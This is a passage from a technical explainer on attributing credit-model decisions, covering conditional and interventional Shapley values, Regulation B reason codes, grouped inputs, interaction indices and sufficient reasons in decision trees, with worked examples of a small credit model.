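The last two rows use the same people, and the shares in each row add up to 1.68. The shares differ between the rows because people with high utilisation are less likely than others to have a young file, and only the conditional rule accounts for this. It uses the 25% rate of young files found among the 40 people with high utilisation, while the interventional rule uses the whole group's rate of 40%.

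### What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

Many inputs in a credit record are correlated, and some determine others exactly. Suppose an applicant owes $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so utilisation is 80%. If the calculation replaces only the utilisation with a reference value of 20%, it runs the model on an impossible record, because the balance and limit still imply 80%. The training data contained no such record, so the model's output may mean very little, but it still affects the attribution. Fixed baselines and interventional replacement both have this problem.

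Conditional averaging avoids impossible records because it uses only combinations that occur, but it can give part of the score to an input that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two yes/no inputs that always agree and a model that reads only the first. In a credit file, suppose half of all applicants have a recent delinquency, and a late-fee flag is on for exactly those people. The small model adds 0.8 for delinquency and ignores the flag. The average applicant gets 0.4 from this term and Applicant A gets 0.8, which leaves 0.4 to explain. Under conditional averaging, knowing either fact reveals the other, so whichever comes first in the order gets the whole 0.4. Averaging the two orders gives 0.2 to each. Interventional replacement gives the whole 0.4 to delinquency.

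This seems to break the dummy axiom, under which an input that changes nothing gets zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom still holds for the value function, which changes when the flag becomes known. The axiom fails for the model, which is what people usually want to explain.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If an applicant's income, balance and file age are all unique to the dollar and the day, no other record matches on any of them. Sundararajan and Najmi show that matching exactly on the training data then gives every input the same share, whatever the model does. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but conditional averaging gave non-zero shares to the other seven as well. A tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten shares identical. One can also count near matches, but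 the shares then depend on how close a match has to be. Most researchers who want conditional values therefore model the relationships among the inputs. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the need for this extra modelling a disadvantage, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large pretrained models to do it.

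### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by treating the inputs as independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the applicant's life, so to learn what one input does, one should set it by hand and leave the others as they normally are. Merely observing that an applicant has high utilisation also reveals something about the applicant's other inputs, whose effects then get mixed in. They hoped to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

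The case against interventional values starts from the impossible records. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that, in risk management, these values can give implausibly large shares to highly correlated inputs because they depend on how the model behaves where there are no data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* still describes the conditional version as the standard one.

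Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, propose that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values should depend on whether the purpose is to explain the model or to learn about the data. They test one case of each. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, in ranked order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to certain in advance, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is exactly the amount by which the score changes when that input is set to its average. The test does show that an applicant who follows a conditional ranking can end up working on inputs that have little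 effect on the score.

For the second case, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Using conditional values, they found more of the 40 genes, because these values share the attribution with genes the model had dropped. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter would prefer that, but a loan applicant is asking about the bank's model.

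The two sides also disagree about discrimination. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a conditional value could make a model look sensitive to a protected characteristic that it does not use. Chen and colleagues consider this behaviour useful, since a model may depend on an excluded characteristic indirectly, through correlated inputs. In their example, a mortality model used waist circumference but not body mass index, yet conditional values gave body mass index a share. Such a share might interest a validator looking for proxies for a protected characteristic. But the validator can't tell from the share whether the model uses the characteristic or only something related to it, and Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations can also find proxies.

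Neither approach describes what would happen if the applicant changed something. Changing one input may change another, as when paying off a card lowers both utilisation and total debt. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a value function that accounts for these effects, and Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, have found a faster way to calculate the resulting Shapley values exactly. Both methods require a diagram of which inputs cause which, and a bank would have to defend that diagram too.

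### The comparisons in Regulation B

Regulation B is the US rule that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons from a credit scoring system "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". A bank therefore couldn't name the late-fee flag in the example above, and if it used conditional values for its notices, it would at least have to remove such inputs.

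The commentary does not prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both assume a scorecard on which more points are better:

- Find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark.
- Find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

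A lender may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either of these two methods. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, but according to the commentary, disclosing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The notice can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without stating whether the applicant's value was too high or too low.

A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so a bank has to use something like Shapley values instead. In the small model, the approved applicants closest to the cutoff are those whose only risk factor is high utilisation. The first table shows that, compared with them, Applicant A's reasons are file age (1.2) and delinquency (0.8), and utilisation contributes nothing. If Applicant A is compared with all 100 people in the training set, assuming one in five has a recent delinquency,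 the interventional Shapley values are 1.14 for utilisation, 0.64 for delinquency and 0.54 for file age, so file age drops from the largest reason to the smallest.

### Grouping the inputs

Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed a procedure that uses baseline Shapley values to choose the reasons in a notice. The bank groups closely related inputs, picks an approved profile as the reference, divides the difference in log odds among the groups, and ranks them by contribution. Each group is one player in the calculation, so its inputs all switch together from the reference's values to the applicant's. Putting balance, limit and utilisation in one group therefore prevents the impossible record described earlier. Grouping also reduces the number of model runs, from 1,024 for ten separate inputs to 32 for five groups.

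The procedure works with any reference. A common choice is the best or nearly best value of every input, but the researchers consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The most helpful reference for the applicant might be the nearest point at which the bank would approve the loan, because it shows the smallest change that would be enough. The bank could restrict the search for that point to inputs the applicant can realistically change. However, the approval boundary is itself an estimate, and using a different reference for every customer would be hard to explain.

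They tested the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs each. They used a neural network to estimate the probability of default and declined anyone above 25%. The reference had the 75th-percentile value of each input and a default probability of 1.6%. One declined applicant had several late accounts and a default probability of 85.8%. When the inputs were kept separate, the largest contributions were 1.85 for the number of accounts 30 days late, 1.71 for the amount past due and 1.57 for credit age. A notice with two reasons would have listed late payment twice and left out credit age. After grouping, delinquency contributed 4.48 and credit age 1.79, so the notice would have listed both.

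Another applicant had made three credit inquiries in the past 12 months and four credit card inquiries in the past 24, while the reference had none. The two counts separately contributed 1.01 and 0.19. Nair and colleagues suspect that the second contribution was so small because the counts are highly correlated and the network happened to rely on the first. Grouping avoided this split by giving inquiries a single contribution of 1.17, second to credit age at 1.93.

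A group's contribution can differ from the sum of its members' separate contributions. For the first applicant, the three delinquency contributions add up to 4.55, but the group's contribution is 4.48. The contribution of credit age also rose from 1.57 to 1.79, although it wasn't grouped with anything. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore warn that a bank can't generally get group contributions by adding up TreeSHAP's outputs.

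The demonstration's weak point is its reference record. The record was assembled from separate percentiles, so it may match no real customer, and its default probability of 1.6% is far below the 25% cutoff. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the demonstrated procedure, and argues for a reference close to the approval boundary.

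### One applicant, two groups of passing borrowers

A bank that compares its declined applicants only with people who narrowly passed must still choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this choice matters in a simulation of credit bureau data. They generated six groups of inputs from three hidden factors: financial stress, credit maturity and credit seeking. They also wrote the formula linking the inputs to default, so they knew everyone's true risk. They ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each, trained a boosted tree model, and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. People who passed with scores within 0.3 log odds of the cutoff formed the passing band.

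In each run they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people from this band, chosen either at random or as the 50 most similar to the applicant. Similarity is the share of the model's trees in which two people end up in the same leaf. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%. At least for the purpose of giving reasons, a bank should therefore put more effort into choosing references than into making its model more accurate.

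One of these applicants was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit, had an account at least 90 days past due, and had last been delinquent a month earlier. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was especially large. The table gives the contributions in log odds.

| Group of inputs | Random passing applicants | Similar passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving credit (limit, balance, utilisation) | −0.07 | 1.14 |
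| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their limits on average, so revolving credit explained almost none of the difference. Only 54% of them had any delinquency. The similar people used 27% of their limits on average. All of them had a delinquency, and 40% had an account at least 90 days past due. Comparing the applicant with people who had similar delinquencies made delinquency look less important.

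A notice based on the random group would list delinquency and then file age, and would not mention revolving credit. File age counted against this applicant, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old, because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately written a formula in which a young file lowers the risk at high utilisation. A real lender's model could learn a pattern that produces an equally odd reason, and the commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even when their relevance isn't clear to the applicant. A notice based on the similar group would list revolving credit and then delinquency, which is probably more useful to this person, who can pay down a card but can't undo a missed payment. The argument for using the random group is that it is closer to the commentary's first method, which averages over everyone near the passing mark.

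### A contribution to a score is not evidence about default

Both columns explain why the model gave this applicant a worse score than certain other people. A credit analyst may want to know something else: how much does the applicant's use of revolving credit reveal about the risk of default, given everything else in the file? Sudjianto and Burakov call their answer conditional weight of evidence. For a group of inputs j it is

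Wⱼ = log odds of default given the whole record − log odds of default given the record without j

Suppose that, before considering revolving credit, we estimate a 10% chance of default from people who match the applicant on everything else. If the applicant's revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. The evidence from revolving credit is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. Unlike the ordinary weight of evidence in a scorecard, this value depends on the rest of the applicant's file.

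For Applicant A, suppose a quarter of the people with high utilisation and a recent delinquency have young files, and the small model's probabilities are correct. The whole group then defaults 29.9% of the time on average. Learning that the file is young raises this to 50%, so the evidence from file age is 0.85. This evidence doesn't depend on the reference applicant, whereas file age's contribution to the score was 0.6 against the clean record and 1.2 against the applicant with high utilisation only. For the simulated applicant with 53% utilisation, the true evidence was 1.05 for revolving credit and 2.01 for delinquency, so both pointed towards default, delinquency more strongly.

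These conditional values need not sum to the total evidence. If two inputs record the same delinquency, each has zero conditional evidence because the other already provides that information. Averaging over all input orders, as Shapley values do, splits the evidence between them and restores the total, but it also gives unused inputs a share again. When the researchers removed instalment debt's own term from their default formula, its conditional evidence fell to exactly zero, but its order-averaged evidence for declined applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116 because instalment debt still indicated financial stress.

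The evidence also depends on the population used for comparison, and a bank usually has repayment data only for people it lent to. If an earlier policy turned away people with high utilisation, the remaining borrowers make a low-risk comparison group. In the simulation, using only past borrowers changed the evidence for declined applicants by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

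Sudjianto and Burakov then applied both measures to 9,443 real records that FICO had released on home equity lines of credit (HELOCs). The data do not include the lenders' decisions, so they set a cutoff that approved half of the applicants and compared each "declined" applicant with 30 people just above the cutoff. Delinquency was the leading reason for 39% of the declined applicants, revolving credit for 32% and file age for 20%. The average contribution to the score was close to the average conditional evidence for delinquency (0.37 and 0.30) and revolving credit (0.36 and 0.33). The figures were 0.22 and 0.14 for file age, and 0.11 and 0.04 for the number and mix of accounts. The true evidence in real data is unknown, so these are estimates that rely on the model being accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov do not propose using them as reasons in a notice, which has to explain the score that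 the bank used.

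## How are interactions between inputs measured?

The Shapley values for Applicant A are 1.6 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency and 0.6 for the young file. An ordinary scorecard that added those amounts for the same three marks would produce the same explanation. But the scorecard would add 0.6 for any young file, whereas the small model adds 1.2 if utilisation is high and nothing otherwise. Telling the two models apart requires measuring the interaction between utilisation and the young file.

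An interaction between two inputs is a difference between differences: the effect of adding input i when j is present, minus its effect when j is absent. If the inputs in a set S already have the applicant's values, this second difference is

Δᵢⱼv(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For utilisation and the young file, the four scores starting from the clean record are −0.8, −2.0, −3.0 and −3.0, so the interaction is −0.8 + 2.0 + 3.0 − 3.0 = 1.2. Starting from a record with a delinquency, the scores are 0, −1.2, −2.2 and −2.2, which also gives 1.2. The interaction between utilisation and delinquency is zero. A three-way interaction is the change in a pair's second difference when a third input is added. It is also zero here, because the second difference for utilisation and the young file is 1.2 with or without a delinquency.

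Single-input Shapley values don't show the 1.2 interaction separately, because the symmetry axiom splits it equally between the two inputs. Each input's value includes 0.6 from the interaction, which is part of utilisation's 1.6 and all of the young file's 0.6.

### Interaction is not correlation

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, stress that an interaction is a property of the model, not a correlation between its inputs. In the invented training set of 100 people, high utilisation and young files are negatively correlated, but their interaction in the small model is positive. The late-fee flag is perfectly correlated with delinquency, but the two don't interact because the model ignores the flag.

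A bank's choice of value function can obscure this distinction. Under conditional averaging, the delinquency term averages 0.4 when neither fact is known and 0.8 when either or both are known. The second difference is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, an apparent interaction between delinquency and an input the model doesn't use. With interventional replacement or a fixed baseline, the second difference is zero.

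Correlation between inputs can also make a learned interaction hard to trust. Nair and colleagues found some interaction in only two pairs of inputs to their simulated credit card model, one pair measuring utilisation and the other debt. Few customers are high on one measure in a pair and low on the other, so the network had little data on such cases to learn from.

### Interactions across all applicants

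Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a whole model into a constant, a function of each input, a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Each function has to average to zero over any one of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the functions are uncorrelated, and the variance of the score is the sum of their variances. Correlated inputs require a more general version of the method.

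Suppose 40% of applicants have high utilisation and 40% have young files, independently of each other. The piece for this pair is 1.2(U − 0.4)(Y − 0.4). For Applicant A it equals 0.43 rather than 1.2, because A is now compared with the average applicant, who already has some of both marks. The rest of the 1.2 goes to the constant and the single-input functions. For someone with a young file and low utilisation, the pair's piece is −0.29, which cancels the 0.29 that the file-age function adds. A product term with a positive coefficient can therefore produce a negative interaction for some applicants. Oh (2026) warns in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that the sign of an interaction depends on the reference as well as the model.

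Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, measures the interaction between two inputs as a single number for the whole population. It is based on partial dependence, the model's average output when an input, or a pair of inputs, is set to chosen values for everybody. H² is the share of the variance in the pair's joint partial dependence that the two single-input curves do not explain, so it is zero when the inputs' effects add up. For utilisation and file age in the training set, H² is 0.14. Because this value is the same for every applicant, it cannot explain an individual refusal.

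Since H² is a share, it can be large for a pair that hardly affects the score. This may be why H² did badly in some of Oh's tests, which used artificial functions of eight inputs with known interactions. When Oh applied H² to the true functions or to random forests fitted to them, the pairs that interact always ranked highest. Only 54% of the top-ranked pairs interacted for XGBoost models, and 15% for neural networks.

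### Interactions in one prediction

In a model with many inputs, the second difference for a pair may vary with S, so an index has to average it. The Shapley interaction index uses

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼv(S)

where the sum covers every coalition S without i and j. These weights count all coalition sizes equally. The index also equals the Shapley value of one input when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. For utilisation that is 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2.

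The drawback is that the numbers don't add up to the prediction. The single-input Shapley values already account for all 3.0 points of Applicant A's difference, and adding the pair's interaction brings the total to 4.2. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for trees, fix this by subtracting half of each pair's interaction from the Shapley value of each input in the pair. Applicant A then gets 1.0 for utilisation, 0.8 for delinquency, 0 for the young file and 1.2 for utilisation and the young file together.

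Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, chose a different way to restore the total. If one stops at pairs, an input on its own gets exactly the change it makes to the reference record, v({i}) − v(∅). A pair gets

(2/d) × Σ Δᵢⱼv(S) / C(d − 1, |S|)

which gives less weight to larger coalitions. This is the only index that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms along with a fifth, the interaction distribution axiom. According to this axiom, when several inputs matter only in combination, none of their joint effect may go to groups smaller than the largest size reported. Single inputs therefore stay free of interactions, while the pairs also absorb everything that involves three or more inputs.

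Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that this favours the largest groups too much. Like KernelSHAP, they fit a simple model to the outputs for all coalitions, but they add a product term zᵢzⱼ for each pair. With suitable weights, the best-fitting coefficients satisfy all four extended axioms, and no other best-fit index does. If the model being explained has no interactions beyond pairs, Faith-Shap reproduces it exactly.

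For the small model's score, SHAP interaction values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree, since nothing in it goes beyond a pair. They need not agree on the decision. Counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the rule "decline if U and (Y or D)" is the same as

UD + UY − UDY

The last term corrects for double-counting an applicant who has all three marks. It is a three-way interaction, and each index has to assign its value to smaller groups.

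| Index | U | D | Y | U and D | U and Y | D and Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| SHAP interaction values | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Delinquency and the young file don't interact in the score, but every index gives them a negative interaction in the decision, because either is enough for a refusal once utilisation is high. The indices disagree about single marks. Shapley–Taylor gives each mark zero, because no single mark gets anyone refused. Faith-Shap gives each 1/6, because it is designed to fit the decisions well overall. Each index's numbers can be added up to predict the decision for the six applicants between the clean record and Applicant A. The Faith-Shap predictions are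 all off by 1/6, while the Shapley–Taylor predictions are exact for the three applicants with one mark and off by 1/3 for the three with two. Shapley–Taylor is therefore the better guide to a single change from the clean record, but Faith-Shap has half the total squared error.

SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap match in this table only because there are three inputs. For a rule that refuses applicants only if they have all four marks, SHAP interaction values give each pair 1/3 and each single mark −1/4. Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5, and Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6 and 0. SHAP interaction values and Faith-Shap therefore assign negative numbers to marks that can only count against an applicant, so a bank that published those numbers line by line would mislead people.

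### Integrated Hessians

For neural networks, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended integrated gradients to pairs. Their method, Integrated Hessians, treats the attribution of one input as a function in its own right and applies integrated gradients to it again. For two different inputs the result is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st × ∂²F(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt

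The second derivative is the smooth counterpart of the second difference. The interaction values for all ordered pairs, including each input paired with itself, add up to the whole difference in output. The values for pairs whose first member is a given input add up to that input's integrated gradient. If the model is a sum of single-input functions, all interactions between different inputs are zero.

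Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as a continuous analogue of Shapley–Taylor, but the two methods give different results even for the small model's score. The integral of st over both variables is 1/4, so the interaction between utilisation and the young file is 1.2/4 = 0.3 in each direction, or 0.6 in total. The other 0.6 goes into the single-input terms, which are 1.3 for utilisation and 0.3 for the young file, even though the young file has no effect of its own.

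Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage and say it occurs because the method varies both inputs together when it should hold one fixed. They keep input i at the applicant's value and use a second Shapley calculation to divide i's attribution among the other inputs. For the young file, this splits the 0.6 into 0 of its own and 0.6 due to utilisation. Their procedure works with any attribution method. They also note that Integrated Hessians gives no interactions for standard ReLU networks, because the output of these networks is made of linear pieces and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

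### The number of combinations

A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and an exact calculation needs the model's output for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. Banks that use boosted trees can avoid most of this work, because two inputs can interact within a tree only if some path from the root to a leaf tests both. In the small model, delinquency is the only input in its tree, so it cannot interact with any other input in the score. In Oh's tests, a program that uses the structure of the trees found all the pairwise interactions among eight inputs in about 0.01 seconds per prediction for XGBoost. With 200 inputs it took 17 seconds, averaged over XGBoost and random forests. Grouping inputs reduces the work for any model. Nair and colleagues put ten inputs into five groups, which reduced the number of pairs from 45 to 10.

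For other models with up to about 20 inputs, an exact answer is still possible. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up Faith-Shap with a tensor train, a chain of small arrays that replaces one very large table. The weights in Faith-Shap's formula depend only on how many inputs a coalition contains, so the program can go through the inputs one by one and keep two running counts. With 20 inputs and over a million coalitions, it finished in under 10 seconds, while the competing programs failed. On smaller problems, it was up to 280 times faster than a baseline program and used as little as 1/290 of the memory. However, the method requires first running the model on every coalition, which would be feasible for the Federal Reserve's 19 characteristics but not for 100 inputs.

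Beyond that size, researchers have to assume that most interactions are negligible. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *SPEX*. They treat each word or sentence as an input and mask it to make it absent. They then rewrite the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. A term's sign depends on whether the number of masked inputs in its group is even or odd. The small credit model needs five of its eight possible terms, but they expect only a small fraction to matter in a long text.

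SPEX finds the important terms without trying them all by using masking patterns from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. The patterns combine many terms into a few sums. If a sum contains only one large term, the changes in the sum's sign under shifted masks show which inputs belong to that term. This works for texts of about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score inputs one at a time. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never fails" as a double negative, while the one-at-a-time methods scored each word as positive.

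SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this to about a tenth by also assuming that when a group of inputs has an important interaction, smaller groups of those inputs usually do too. They tested this assumption on samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They removed one input at a time from the strongest interactions and checked whether the remaining group was also among the strongest. On average, this was true more than 80% of the time.

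Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns because a tree tends to test an input that matters by itself before testing the inputs it interacts with. ProxySPEX therefore masks the text at random, fits boosted trees to the language model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. The results were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those of LASSO, a linear method that keeps only the most useful inputs. The assumption would fail for an "exclusive or" rule, in which two inputs matter together but neither has any effect on average.

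Errors in a stand-in model can distort the interactions computed from it. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce ProxySHAP to correct for this. It computes the exact interactions of the fitted trees, then uses the same model runs to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and the best regression method. The correction is noisy, and for groups of k inputs out of n, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, because with more inputs or larger groups it can make the estimates worse.

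These accuracy figures measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on inputs with random parts removed. A review with half its words masked is as unusual as a credit record whose balance contradicts its utilisation, so even when the accuracy is high, the interactions may not describe how the model handles ordinary text.

### What a negative interaction means

Even an exact interaction value can leave out what a person most needs to know. For example, one bank refuses anyone with a recent delinquency or a public record, and it refuses an applicant who has both. Another bank refuses only people with both high utilisation and a young file, so it accepts an applicant with high utilisation and an older file. Assume that each of these four traits occurs independently in half of all applicants. At the first bank, the refusal rate is 1 when both facts about the applicant are known,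 1 when only one is known, and 0.75 when neither is known, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. At the second bank, the rate is 0 when both facts are known, 0.5 when only the high utilisation is known, 0 when only the older file is known, and 0.25 when neither is known, so the interaction is also 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

This is Oh's example in credit terms. At the first bank, the marks substitute for each other, so removing only one would not help. At the second, the older file switches off the effect of high utilisation. Oh tried to distinguish substitution from switching off by the sign and size of interaction values, but misclassified every such case.

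Oh's remedy is to compare three effects: that of the input alone, that of the input with the rest of the applicant's record in place, and that of the rest of the record without the input. When the rest of the record weakens an input's effect, Oh labels the input "redundant" if the rest makes up at least half of what was lost, and "gated" otherwise. The other labels are "standalone", "amplified", "reversed" and "inactive". On fitted models, these rules identified 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. Applying the rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, once Oh added up the attributions of all the other inputs. Shapley methods can therefore provide the missing information, though the interaction value alone does not contain it.

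The labels also distinguish inputs that ordinary attributions score almost the same. When Oh compared inputs with almost equal SHAP values on four real datasets, the labels differed in 45% to 57% of the comparisons.

### Putting an interaction into words

With the clean record as the reference, Oh's rules label Applicant A's delinquency "standalone" and the other two marks "amplified". An explanation could read: "Your short credit history counted against you because you are using most of your credit limit. With low card balances it would have made no difference." The applicant can see from this which of the two to change, but could not from "utilisation 1.6, young file 0.6". Baniecki and colleagues' breakdown supplies the numbers for this explanation, because it shows that all of the young file's 0.6 depends on utilisation.

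A notice that lists one factor per line cannot show that one factor's effect depends on another, so a bank would have to split the interaction between the factors. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue against always splitting it equally. They move the inputs in small steps from the refused record to an approved one and credit each input with the change in the interaction caused by its own steps. If the interaction were 1.2 × U² × Y, where U is utilisation as a fraction from 0 to 1 and Y is the young file, utilisation would get 0.8 and the young file 0.4. For 1.2 × U × Y, their method and an equal split both give each input 0.6.

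They tested this on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 applicants. In one case, having a checking account and a better credit history together raised the predicted chance of being creditworthy by 13 percentage points beyond their separate effects. An equal split gives 6.6 points to each, but their method gave 11.4 to the checking account and 1.8 to the credit history. Compared with an equal split, their method changed the order of the factors for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%), so most notices would therefore list the factors in the same order under either rule. Where the order changes, it depends on an assumption about how the inputs move between the two records, and a real applicant's inputs may not change that way.

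Statements about the score can also fail to explain the decision. With the clean record again as the reference, Oh's rules label both delinquency and short history "inactive" in Applicant A's refusal. Neither leads to refusal by itself, and removing either one from A's record leaves the refusal in place. Yet the bank would approve the loan if A had neither. The labels don't reflect this because they depend only on each input's effect in isolation and in the full record. A more accurate explanation would be that high utilisation leads to refusal when combined with either a recent delinquency or a short history. No list of contributions, even one with a line for every pair, states this rule directly.

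## Can the path to a decision be read off from trees, rules and multi-stage systems?

A decision tree can express such a rule directly. One tree for the small model tests utilisation first and approves the application if it is low. If utilisation is high, the tree tests file age and declines anyone with a young file. For older files, it runs a third test, declining applicants with a recent delinquency and approving the rest. Unlike the two boosted trees that add up to the score, this tree ends in decisions. Applicant A is declined after two tests, and the decision path is "high utilisation, young file, decline".

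Reading off a path requires no reference record and no assumption about unknown inputs, which is partly why people regard decision trees as self-explanatory. The path accurately records the steps the program took, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know why the application failed.

### One rule, two trees

A different tree could test for delinquency before file age. It would make the same decisions for all eight kinds of applicant, but Applicant A's path would be "high utilisation, recent delinquency, decline". A lender that copied its reasons from the path would cite a short credit history with the first tree and missed payments with the second. The table compares the two trees for the three kinds of applicant the bank declines.

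| Applicant's marks | Path if file age comes before delinquency | Path if delinquency comes before file age | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, D and Y (Applicant A) | U, Y | U, D | U with Y; U with D |
| U and D | U, not Y, D | U, D | U with D |
| U and Y | U, Y | U, not D, Y | U with Y |

For an applicant with high utilisation, a recent delinquency and an older file, the first tree tests file age before it tests for the delinquency. The file age test is unnecessary because the tree refuses anyone with high utilisation and a recent delinquency, whatever the age of their file. An applicant who read this path might think that their long credit history had counted against them.

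### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. If κ(x) is the decision for a record x, and v is the applicant's record, a set of inputs S is sufficient when

κ(x) = κ(v) for every record x that has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

It is a sufficient reason if, in addition, removing any input from S would break this condition. "Smallest" means only this, so one applicant can have sufficient reasons with different numbers of inputs.

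To find such a reason for Applicant A, we start with all three marks and try to drop them one at a time. We can drop delinquency, because high utilisation and a young file guarantee a refusal without it. We can't then drop either of the other two, since low utilisation would lead to approval, and so would an older file with no delinquency. This leaves U and Y. If we drop file age first, we are left with U and D. There is no third reason, because high utilisation alone does not guarantee a refusal, and neither do a delinquency and a young file together.

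*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes another method, which starts from the paths to the opposite decision. The first tree has two paths to approval. Applicant A misses one because of utilisation and the other because of file age and delinquency. A sufficient reason has to block both paths, so it must contain utilisation and at least one of file age and delinquency. The same comparison shows what would have to change for A to get the loan: either utilisation, or both file age and delinquency.

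### How much of a path is needless?

Izza and colleagues measured how often tree paths contain unnecessary inputs. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI, and checked each path by letting its inputs take any value, one at a time. They kept an input if this could change the decision and dropped it otherwise. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one unnecessary input.

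The Interpretable AI tree for a lending dataset had 23 paths, of which 73% contained needless inputs. On average, a quarter of the inputs in those paths were needless. The paths covered 80% of all possible records, although not necessarily 80% of real applicants. For the "german" dataset, 38% of the 13 paths contained needless inputs, but they covered only 10% of possible records.

Interpretable AI's trees were at most six levels deep. Paths in deeper trees can contain far more unnecessary tests. In an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of 40 tests to five or six inputs. Some of that reduction may come from ITI's trees often testing the same input more than once.

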